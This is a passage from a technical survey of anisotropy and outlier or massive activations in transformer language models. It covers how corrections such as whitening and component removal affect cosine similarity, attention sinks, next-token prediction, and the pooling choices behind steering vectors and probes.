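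Spearman's rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector, then correlates the ranks. For example, the vectors $a = (50, 1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $b = (50, 4, 3, 2, 1)$ share one huge coordinate, and their other coordinates are in opposite order. Their cosine is 0.996, but their rank correlation is 0. The huge coordinate still ranks first in both vectors, but one shared rank would hardly matter in a vector of 768 coordinates. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences, gained 0.028. Euclidean distance, which squares the differences, did slightly worse than cosine.

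Parupudi checked several other explanations. Model size doesn't explain the split, since Qwen2.5-7B gained 0.067 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which is equally large, gained 0.004. Pooling doesn't either, because gains ranged from −0.001 to 0.148 among mean-pooled encoders alone. The split appeared in all three types of task and remained when Parupudi rescaled every vector to length 1.

The share of variance in the largest coordinate best predicted the gain, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the 19 encoders. The linear correlation was 0.95, or 0.91 without GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate. The share was 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 3% in Mistral-7B and 0.2% in BGE-large, an encoder trained for sentence similarity.

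To test whether the concentrated variance causes the problem, Parupudi removed the principal components with the most variance and recomputed the scores. On the anisotropic encoders, removing one component raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and the labels from 0.324 to 0.364 and cut the alternatives' advantage by 38%. Removing ten raised the correlation to 0.417 and cut the advantage by 87%, while removing ten random directions cut it by only 10%. On the other ten encoders, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, so those components contained useful information.

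Parupudi does not call this clean proof of a cause, because removing the top directions "also removes whatever else lives in them". The random control makes it unlikely that deleting any ten directions would help, but it does not identify which property of the top ten caused the problem. Those directions could, for example, encode position, length and punctuation together.

Removing ten components also closed only about a third of the gap to the ten well-spread encoders, on which cosine scored 0.602. Most of those encoders were trained specifically to place similar sentences close together, and correcting the geometry does not provide that training.

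### What each correction discards

Removing top components, the method Parupudi used, is also known as "all-but-the-top". The researcher subtracts the mean $\mu$, finds the principal components $p_1, \dots, p_k$ with the most variance, and subtracts each vector's projection onto them:

$$h' = (h-\mu) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(p_j \cdot (h-\mu)\big)\,p_j$$

Removing $k$ components discards everything along those directions, including any meaning. The right $k$ also varies. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven components and found poor agreement with human ratings in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing one worked better in RoBERTa, but no choice of $k$ helped significantly in GPT-2.

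Standardization keeps every coordinate but puts them all on the same scale:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of coordinate $i$ over a large sample. Standardization removes the offset and the differences in spread between coordinates. It works well if the excess variance lies in single coordinates, but not if it lies along a direction that combines several of them. Suppose two coordinates have a variance of 900 along their diagonal and 1 perpendicular to it. Each coordinate then has a variance of 450.5, so standardization shrinks both equally, and the diagonal still holds 99.9% of the variance.

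Whitening handles the diagonal case. With the covariance matrix written as $D\Lambda D^\top$, where the columns of $D$ are the principal components and $\Lambda$ holds their variances, the version that Hämmerl and colleagues used is

$$h' = D\,\Lambda^{-1/2} D^\top (h-\mu)$$

Whitening rotates the centred vector onto the principal components, divides each entry by its standard deviation, and rotates back. Afterwards every direction has variance 1, so a direction that contained almost nothing but noise counts as much as any other. Whitening also changes what a vector's length means. *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (Korun, 2026) found modest differences in hidden-state length between groups of prompts in an experiment on GPT-2-small, and whitening removed almost all of these differences.

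Normalizing flows go beyond rescaling. Hämmerl and colleagues describe BERT-flow, which leaves BERT unchanged and trains a separate invertible function $f$ that turns its sentence vectors into an evenly spread cloud. The training maximises the probability of the observed vectors:

$$\log p(h) = \log p_Z\big(f(h)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

The first term rewards $f$ for sending vectors to likely points of a standard bell-shaped distribution $p_Z$. The second accounts for how much $f$ stretches the space, which prevents $f$ from sending every vector to the centre. Because $f$ is invertible, it loses no information about individual vectors. But it bends straight lines, so a concept that had the same direction everywhere before the flow may have different directions in different places afterwards.

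Rank-based measures don't require a sample to estimate a mean or covariance. They use only the order of each vector's coordinates, not their sizes. The ranks depend on the choice of axes, so rotating all vectors together can change their rank correlation but not their cosine similarity.

### Scores after correction

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four of these corrections with human ratings of 4,577 word pairs. Standardization worked best, improving agreement in nearly all layers except the early ones of BERT. Earlier work had found that a model's last layers agreed much less with human ratings than its middle layers did. After standardization, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones, so they already contained the information about meaning. Comparing ranks helped in every layer, though often less than standardization. Subtracting the mean alone helped most models but failed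 in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three high-variance coordinates still dominated the cosine similarity. This is expected mathematically, because subtracting the mean doesn't change a coordinate's variance.

Hämmerl and colleagues tested corrections for anisotropy by having XLM-R pick out the English translation of a sentence from about 1,000 candidates. Deleting coordinate 588, the source of most of the model's anisotropy, raised retrieval accuracy only from 50.4% to 53.0%. Deleting 18 large coordinates raised it to 60.1%. A coordinate can therefore cause most of the anisotropy but lower retrieval accuracy only slightly, presumably because its main effect is to add a constant to every similarity score.

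Whitening and a cluster-based method both did better than deletion. The cluster-based method groups the sentences, centres each group and removes that group's top 12 components. The table gives retrieval accuracy and then the correlation with human similarity ratings averaged over four test sets. S-BERT here is a multilingual model made by further training XLM-R on translated sentences.

| Encoder | Retrieval: raw | Whitened | Cluster-based | Ratings: raw | Whitened | Cluster-based |
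|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 50.4% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Multilingual BERT | 37.5% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Multilingual S-BERT | 85.2% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Both corrections bring the average cosine almost exactly to 0 in all three models, but their effects on agreement with human ratings differ widely. XLM-R's agreement improves greatly but remains well below that of uncorrected S-BERT, and S-BERT's falls slightly.

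Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, tested five encoders already trained for comparing texts, each on several hundred tasks. Removing only the direction of the mean changed an encoder's average score by −0.05 to +0.69 percentage points. Full whitening lowered the average score of all five, by 0.64 to 5.18 points. In a larger audit of 38 encoders, removing the mean direction clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly harmed it in none. That count probably overstates how often removal helps, because Ren and colleagues added encoders with large means after noticing that those benefited most.

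Whitening helped XLM-R and hurt these encoders, probably because they were trained for similarity. That training gives more variance to directions that distinguish meanings, and whitening undoes this. The samples used to compute the transformation also differed. Hämmerl and colleagues used the test sentences, and Ren and colleagues used Wikipedia. Whitening is therefore not a safe default. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) proposes it for tests that measure social bias through cosines between words, because anisotropy can shrink or inflate the measured bias, but it is not a safe default there either.

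Small samples can also make groups look different when they aren't. Korun compared groups of prompts written to provoke three kinds of false statement. One measure computed on whitened hidden states separated the groups in 90% of 20 runs with 15 prompts per group, but in only 5% with 30 per group. The false separation came from the 16 directions with the most variance, where the first 15 prompts in each group happened to differ.

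Cosine similarity can rank sentence pairs correctly even when its scale is wrong. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) studied six popular sentence encoders whose Spearman correlations with human ratings were between 0.81 and 0.86. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 out of 1 in one encoder and 0.19 in another. Tacheny fitted an increasing curve for each encoder to convert its cosines into ratings. For the encoder E5, this reduced the average gap between score and rating from 0.354 to below 0.02. The method can correct similarity thresholds but not ranking errors, because an increasing curve cannot reverse the order of any two pairs.

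### The dispute over isotropy

These results suggest that the average cosine between random pairs is a poor measure of harm. In Parupudi's data, replacing cosine with other measures did not help E5-large, which had an average of 0.70, but did help E5-Mistral, which had an average of 0.41. *Lost in State Space* (Wagh and Singh, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.98 for mean-pooled RoBERTa sentence vectors, yet those cosines had a Spearman correlation of 0.65 with human ratings. Nearly all the variation fell within a narrow range near 1, but the cosines kept much of the order of the human ratings.

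The average cosine's sensitivity to the offset also explains why findings about centring seem to conflict. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) describes earlier evidence that anisotropy is mainly a drift of all vectors in one direction, and that subtracting the mean leaves an almost perfectly isotropic space. But in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, centring lowered the average cosine without restoring agreement with human ratings.

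Another objection is that a cloud of embeddings can look narrow from the origin and still have structure inside it. Parupudi reports that Cai and colleagues found separate clusters within the cloud that were more isotropic than the cloud as a whole. Hämmerl and colleagues report that Ding and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-like models with added terms that encourage isotropy and found no consistent improvement. Ding and colleagues suggested that the models already benefit from local isotropy.

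Useful clusters can require unequal variance across directions. Suppose two groups of texts sit at −10 and +10 on one axis, and 100 other coordinates contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. The groups are 20 apart, while noise alone typically separates two texts by about 14. Whitening shrinks the distance between the groups to about 2 but leaves the separation from noise at about 14, so a text's nearest neighbours would often come from the wrong group.

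In some experiments, anisotropy appears harmless or even beneficial. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* introduces a training penalty that can increase or decrease isotropy. Across three language models and nine fine-tuning tasks, making the hidden states less isotropic tended to improve performance. However, later weights can adapt to the geometry during fine-tuning, whereas cosine similarity between stored vectors is computed directly, without any such adjustment.

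In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) distinguish a model's quality from the reliability of similarity measurements. They fine-tuned 21 models on English tasks and tested them in other languages. The average cosine similarity between random pairs was 0.99 in OPT-6.7B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, but their average accuracies were 0.41, 0.67 and 0.65. Anisotropy by itself therefore didn't prevent good transfer between languages.

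The concentration of variance in a few directions distorted some attempts to measure how much languages share in a model's embedding space. One method keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, which in several models left just two components. It gave the multilingual XGLM-4.5B the same score, 0.03, as the mostly English OPT-6.7B. Counting nearest neighbours from other languages in the full space was more informative. This method gave XGLM-4.5B 0.44 and OPT-6.7B 0.15, and across all 21 models its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with accuracy in other languages.

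Comparing models raises a further problem. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed vectors for 21 emotions in 12 small models, made a table of the cosine distances between the emotions for each model, and correlated the tables across models. The correlations were between 0.74 and 0.92 among the instruction-tuned versions of five model families. The base version of Gemma-3 1B, which had an average random-pair cosine of 0.997, had correlations of only about 0.2 with every other model.

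Jeong points out that subtracting a baseline from each model's table and dividing by the table's spread cannot correct for this. If every entry $x$ becomes $(x-a)/b$ with $b>0$, the order of the entries stays the same, and so does the Spearman correlation. The Pearson correlation doesn't change either, because the covariance and the product of the standard deviations change by the same factor. Ethayarajh's baseline subtraction is a correction of this type. It makes an individual cosine easier to interpret, but it cannot make two models' tables more comparable.

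The argument doesn't apply to standardization, whitening or component removal, since these change the vectors before anyone computes a cosine. Jeong acknowledges this and recommends reporting the average cosine with every comparison and treating results as unreliable when that average exceeds about 0.95.

The algebra is sound, but the threshold has little support because it rests on one extreme model. That model's hidden states became numerically unstable in its later layers at the precision Jeong used. The instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B had an average cosine of 0.982 and still reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.63 with the five other instruction-tuned models. Jeong also subtracted the average over all emotions from each vector, which removes a shared offset, so the offset alone is unlikely to explain Gemma's low correlations. Uneven variance or rounding errors are more plausible causes.

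### Similarity benchmarks and steering

Vectors can score well on similarity benchmarks without representing much meaning. In *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025) gave every token a random vector, combined these into sentence vectors, and applied the kind of corrections described above. The resulting vectors scored almost as well on similarity benchmarks as vectors derived from BERT.

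Random word vectors can detect shared words because random vectors of length 1 are almost orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. If two sentences each contain $n$ different words and share $k$ of them, the dot product of their summed vectors is about $k$ and each sum has a length of about $\sqrt{n}$, so the cosine is about $k/n$. Two ten-word sentences with six words in common would score about 0.6. A correction to the embeddings could therefore raise a benchmark score by making the cosine a better detector of word overlap.

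A correction to hidden states may also improve agreement with similarity ratings by removing a concept that a steering vector needs. "Could you please close the window?" and "Shut the window" make the same request, so a person would probably rate them as very similar in meaning. Deleting politeness from the hidden states would bring the two sentences closer together and could improve agreement with the ratings, but it would also ruin a politeness vector. Parupudi's caveat about the removed directions is therefore more serious for steering than for sentence comparison.

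The corrections also affect a mean difference differently from the way they affect a cosine. Whitening multiplies the centred hidden states by a matrix $W$, so the mean difference $v$ becomes $Wv$. To add it to ordinary hidden states, a researcher has to convert it back with $W^{-1}$, which gives

$$W^{-1}Wv = v$$

Whitening or standardizing a steering vector $v$ and then converting it back to the original space returns $v$ unchanged, however much the transformation improves the cosine similarities. Adding the transformed vector $Wv$ without converting it back would change the steering vector, but similarity scores are no reason to expect that change to help. Removing top components changes $v$ permanently because the deleted components can't be recovered. A flow generally gives no single steering vector in the original space, because the same step in the transformed space corresponds to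 different steps at different hidden states.

A change's effect on cosine similarity is also a poor guide to its effect on a model's output. When Timkey and van Schijndel set the dominant coordinates in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero, the predicted next tokens barely changed, though results could differ for other layers and models. A low-variance direction can have little effect on cosine similarity but a large effect on the output if the next layer amplifies it. To find out whether centring or any other correction improves a steering vector, researchers have to run the steered model and judge its answers.

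## Experiments on the unusually large dimensions

The large coordinates often distort cosine similarity, which is a reason to delete or rescale them. But the model may still rely on them, and saved hidden states are not enough to tell whether it does. Researchers have tested this by changing the large values while a model runs, and by training models in which those values never form.

### How the first token becomes an attention sink

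Massive activations begin in one or two early layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced them step by step in several Llama and Qwen models. The feed-forward network in these models computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}h)\big)$$

where $h$ is the normalised hidden state, each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves large negative ones close to zero. Because the output contains products of two quantities that both grow with $h$, it can grow with the square of the input. For the few coordinates $k$ that become massive, it is roughly

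$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2$$

Here $s$ is a direction that all these coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large number. An input along $s$ makes all these coordinates massive at once, in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token ends up pointing along $s$ because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every prompt, and this map turns almost any token towards $s$. In each of seven models, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first. The same items rarely did so later in a text, so the activations depend on position and have little to do with meaning. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, which has a similar effect.

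The residual stream then carries the values through the middle layers, whose additions to these coordinates are hundreds of times smaller. One or more late layers cancel the values by adding numbers of similar size and opposite sign.

Before each attention step, RMSNorm divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, a single value of 2,622 makes the divisor about 41. This shrinks an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 to about 0.005, whereas it would become about 1 if all the other coordinates were of similar size. At the first token, the normalised vector consists mostly of the massive coordinates in their fixed proportions, so it is nearly the same for every text.

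A constant input also gives a constant key. In some attention heads, the queries of other tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and the first token receives most of the attention whatever word it is.

Two other groups revised the first step. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the normalisation just before the feed-forward network already amplifies the first token much more than the others. Mao, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, 2026) questioned the formula with $s$, which assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged at the affected tokens. Of the six models they checked, only LLaMA2-7B came close to meeting this assumption.

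Mao and colleagues attribute massive activations to a single coordinate of the normalised input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 was 8.8 at the first token of one example, and every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the network random numbers, moving the largest number to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to either of two other coordinates did not.

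They then edited coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences. The first token's average share of attention fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when they set the coordinate to −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 0.89 at every value from −2.5 upward, including zero. Ordinary tokens in their example had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at that coordinate but no massive activations, so something else about the first token must contribute.

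### Setting massive activations to zero or to their average

In the best-known intervention, from 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower means better prediction) and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | Accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | Accuracy |
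|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no harm. The model therefore depends on the massive activations being large, but not on their varying with the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared them to a bias, the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 141.

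Newer architectures also depend on massive values. Many recent models alternate full attention with linear attention, which needs less computation because it compresses the earlier text into a state of fixed size. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that the massive values in such models peak just before each full-attention layer. When they set the first token's four largest coordinates to zero at each of these points in six models, average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 66.8% on a test of physical common sense, and from 36.9% to 4.3% on one version of a test of finding a fact hidden in a long text. Setting four random coordinates to zero had almost no effect in the two models where they tried it.

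Su and colleagues also replaced the values with the mean of each coordinate, and retrieval accuracy still fell. This need not contradict the 2024 result, because the two studies used different averages. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the average of the massive values themselves, which kept them large, whereas Su and colleagues used an average that removed the peaks.

Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, tested whether the sink depends on these coordinates by holding three of them at zero or at their median, for every token and at every layer. Average attention to the first token fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B, but barely changed in GPT-2 (0.547 to 0.550) and rose from 0.640 to 0.713 in Pythia-410M. The prediction loss more than doubled in all three models, while changing random coordinates barely affected it. These coordinates must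 therefore matter for something other than the sink in GPT-2 and Pythia. Li used only eight texts. The intervention also changed ordinary tokens, so the increase in loss cannot all be attributed to massive activations.

A milder intervention can help slightly. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues masked the coordinates of the first token's attention input that normalisation amplifies most. This weakened the sink without removing it, and scores on five benchmarks rose by 0.1 to 0.9 points.

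### Attention sinks without massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues concluded that massive activations cause attention to concentrate on the tokens where they occur. When they trained models with explicit bias terms in the attention layers, massive activations did not form. The 2026 experiments show that the link between massive activations and attention concentration depends on the architecture.

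Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
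| As above, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Bounded function instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Loss only from position 1,024 onward | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Normalising a block's output limits how much the block can add to the residual stream, so huge values cannot build up. The bounded function works on each coordinate separately, so it cannot turn one huge value into a constant vector. Models with either change still used the first token as a sink, through some other mechanism.

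The gate multiplies each head's output by a number computed from the current hidden state, so a head can contribute almost nothing. This made attention sinks largely unnecessary. Gates that did not depend on the current hidden state left the sinks and the massive activations largely in place.

The last row shows the opposite separation, with activations ten times larger than usual but few sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough, which matters less if the model trains only on predictions with a long context.

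These results are consistent with the collapse in the 2024 experiment. A model trained without massive activations can learn another solution, but if a model has already been trained with them, its weights depend on them.

Other work also finds that massive activations can shrink without weakening attention sinks. In a small pilot, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that a different way of combining layers cut the average largest value from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to sinks rose slightly, from 0.183 to 0.202. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a change to training gradients that suppressed massive activations but left the sinks in place. Gating may be less complete in hybrid models, where Su and colleagues found that it shrank the peaks before full-attention layers but did not remove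 them.

Most released models still have massive activations. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that 20 of 24 recent checkpoints met the 2024 definition (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). The largest values were in the hundreds in the Qwen3.5 family, which gates its full-attention layers, and almost 700,000 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A token with massive activations has a hidden state with a far larger norm than those of its neighbours, which gives the matrix of a text's hidden states one dominant singular value (*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, 2026). If a researcher includes this token when computing principal components, the first component may do little more than separate it from the other tokens.

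### Last-layer dimensions that favour frequent tokens

Outlier dimensions are large at most tokens, so they cannot work by marking one token as a sink. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied them in the last layer of eight models. They gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and had it predict the next token. They counted a dimension as an outlier if its median value over all passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer. This selected 4 to 38 of each model's several thousand dimensions, and the researchers then set those selected dimensions to zero.

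| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
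| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Deleting the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, deleting the outlier dimensions made the predictions more varied because the models predicted common words less often. Keeping only the outlier dimensions and setting the rest to zero had the opposite effect. Pythia-12B then predicted only 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

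Each next-token score is a dot product with the final hidden state, so it is the exact sum of a part from the outlier dimensions and a part from the rest. In Pythia-12B, the outlier dimensions added about 5 to the score of "the" even in passages where the model predicted "States", but the other dimensions added more to "States". Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outlier dimensions supply a nearly constant push towards common words, which the other dimensions override when the context calls for a rarer word.

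Pythia's training history fits this account. After 500 steps the model had one outlier dimension and already predicted common words too often. Over 20 outlier dimensions had appeared by step 3,000, but deleting them hardly reduced accuracy until later in training. The preference for common words therefore came first, and the specialised dimensions became responsible for it later.

The last three models are exceptions. OPT and Gemma hardly used their outlier dimensions to choose tokens. StableLM relied heavily on its outlier dimensions, but deleting them made its predictions less varied. Macocco and colleagues did not determine why.

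A mean difference cancels whatever is constant across texts in these dimensions, so only the part that varies can affect it. Macocco and colleagues set the dimensions to zero and did not try setting them to their average, so the loss of accuracy could come from either the constant or the varying part. Some of the dimensions did vary with the frequency of the token the model was about to predict. If the polite texts tend to stop where a common word is likely to follow, and the impolite ones where a rarer word is, a mean difference of last-token states would include this difference in frequency. The risk is greatest in the final layer, since most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers.

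### Position, frequency and task information

Earlier evidence comes mostly from BERT and RoBERTa, which encode text rather than generate it. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) found that coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of BERT's token vectors, and that coordinate 588 had the highest value in all of RoBERTa's. The same coordinates stand out in the position vectors these models add to their input, although in BERT only the vector for the first position has the outlier.

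Luo and colleagues gave two further reasons to connect the outliers with position. First, they trained a probe to predict a token's position, multiplied each weight by the coordinate's value, and found the largest products at the outliers. But this measure favours any large coordinate, and because the probe had no constant term, a large coordinate that never changed could have served as one. Second, they trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and outliers appeared only in the model with position vectors. But the other model had a perplexity of 354, compared with 4.3. It hardly learned to model language, which could explain why it had no outliers.

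*Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) linked outliers in the same two models to how often each token occurs in the pretraining data. The sizes of the outliers also correlated with attention to the special tokens that BERT-like models use for classification. BERT's classification token always comes first, so it is hard to separate position from attention as an explanation. The link with frequency recurs across these studies, but its direction varies. Macocco and colleagues note that deleting BERT's outliers seemed to make it predict frequent tokens more often, the opposite of their own result, and suggest that the type of model or the definition of an outlier may explain the difference.

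Outlier dimensions can also hold information about a task. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, fine-tuned eight small models on five tasks, each with two possible answers. They then predicted the answers by applying a threshold to just the dimension with the most variance. Average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7% in GPT-2. In BERT it fell from 83.6% to 69.4%, though on one task BERT's fifth-largest outlier did almost as well as the full model.

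This result shows that a dimension's large variance can come from the concept a researcher wants to measure. Fine-tuning probably put much of the task information in the outlier dimensions, since they were already outliers before the models were trained on the tasks, so the result doesn't establish that an outlier dimension in an untuned model represents sentiment or politeness.

### Deleting from a measurement and deleting from a model

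In BERT, removing outlier dimensions from saved vectors has a different effect from disabling them inside the model. Luo and colleagues used cosine similarity between saved vectors to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Setting BERT's outlier dimension to zero raised accuracy slightly, from 67.5% to 68.4%. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling a few outlier dimensions inside BERT-like models significantly reduced performance, although the change affected less than 0.0001% of the parameters. Unlike cosine similarity, the next layer has learned weights that can adjust for a value that is always large.

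Much of what these dimensions contain is therefore surface statistics, but a model may still need them. Deleting them can reduce accuracy even in the final layer. Timkey and van Schijndel saw hardly any change in the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet after deleting dominant coordinates there, but six of the eight models that Macocco and colleagues tested lost between 5 and 19 points of accuracy.

A third option, available in steering, is to set the steering vector's entries to zero at the large coordinates and add the rest, which leaves the model's own values there unchanged. This should avoid the collapse that followed when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed massive activations in the model itself. It also loses little information from those activations, because their values hardly depend on the text. Zeroing the vector's entries at outlier dimensions is riskier. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned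 GPT-2 on film reviews and found that one such dimension was enough to classify reviews as positive or negative with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for the whole model. Removing that dimension's entry could therefore take away much of a sentiment vector.

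## Experiments on which tokens are read

Massive activations appear at only one or two tokens of a text, so they can affect a steering vector only if the pooling rule includes those tokens. An average over all tokens always includes them, and the LLaMA2-7B example showed how this could make the steering vector reflect differences in text length.

### How pooling can leak length

Suppose that the first token has nearly the same hidden state $s$ in every text. The mean over a text of $L$ tokens is then

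$$\bar h = \frac{s}{L} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=2}^{L} h_t$$

Suppose $s$ has length 2,000, every impolite text has 40 tokens, and every polite text has 50. The first term then has length 50 in the impolite texts and 40 in the polite ones, so the mean difference contains a component of length 10 that comes from the token counts rather than from politeness. For comparison, a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates of 0.2, the typical value in LLaMA2-7B, has a length of about 13.

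The leak is smaller in longer texts. With texts of 400 and 500 tokens, the component has a length of only 1. Giving both sets the same average length does not remove the leak, because the leak depends on the average of $1/L$. If all the impolite texts have 40 tokens, while half the polite ones have 20 and half have 60, both sets average 40 tokens, but the first term averages 50 in the impolite set and 67 in the polite set.

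The obvious remedy, as with a training loss, is to leave the first token out of the average. This may not be enough in a model like LLaMA2-7B, where the first full stop can also have massive activations. It would be safer to drop every token whose hidden state has a far larger norm than those around it.

Max pooling, which scores every token and keeps the highest score, is also affected by text length. If the scores of irrelevant tokens behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 100 is 2.5. A long text can therefore pass a probe's threshold just by having more tokens.

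Length enters differently when two texts share every token except the last. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used such pairs to test whether 15 language models recognise false claims. They followed each claim with a question about its truth, ending one version with "Yes" and the other with "No", and trained probes on the difference between the two hidden states. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so all the hidden states before the last token are identical and cancel, including the first token's:

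$$\bar h_{\text{Yes}} - \bar h_{\text{No}} = \frac{h_{\text{Yes}} - h_{\text{No}}}{L}$$

Mean pooling gives the last-token difference divided by the length of the prompt. Gorbett and colleagues found a cosine of 0.99999 between the mean-pooled and last-token differences on 5,030 short factual statements. Averaging adds no information about the claim, but dividing by length can change how claims rank. If a 100-token claim has a last-token score of 3 and a 20-token claim has a score of 1, their mean-pooled scores are 0.03 and 0.05, so the shorter claim now ranks higher.

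The median prompt had 17 to 20 tokens for those factual statements and about 195 for film reviews, so mean pooling shrank the film-review differences roughly ten times as much. Switching to the last token raised the detection score of mean-difference probes by 0.022 and left that of logistic probes unchanged. The share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 11.0% to 9.1% with mean-difference probes and from 12.2% to 8.8% with logistic probes. With mean-difference probes, results improved by less than one percentage point on the short factual statements and by nine points on a dataset with longer claims.

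### Which tokens detect a concept best

In PoolBench, which compared 19 pooling rules, Agarwal limited most texts to between 300 and 500 tokens. For seven of the 17 concepts, the two texts in a rewritten pair could also differ by at most 25 tokens, which greatly reduces the leak. If $s$ has length 2,000, as in the illustration, the length of $s/L$ differs by only 0.5 between texts of 300 and 325 tokens. But the texts for deference had between 8 and 128 tokens, and over that range the length of $s/L$ falls from 250 to 16.

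PoolBench's detection score is the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance. The best rule, a window-based one that Agarwal calls hierarchical, averaged 0.780, compared with 0.770 for the mean and 0.764 for the last token. Six concepts scored above 0.90 with nearly every sensible rule, and five were undetectable with all of them. On the six in between, which include toxicity, frustration and the sentiment of film reviews, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Two of these six, toxicity and deference, have unusually short texts, so length may account for part of the gap in this group.

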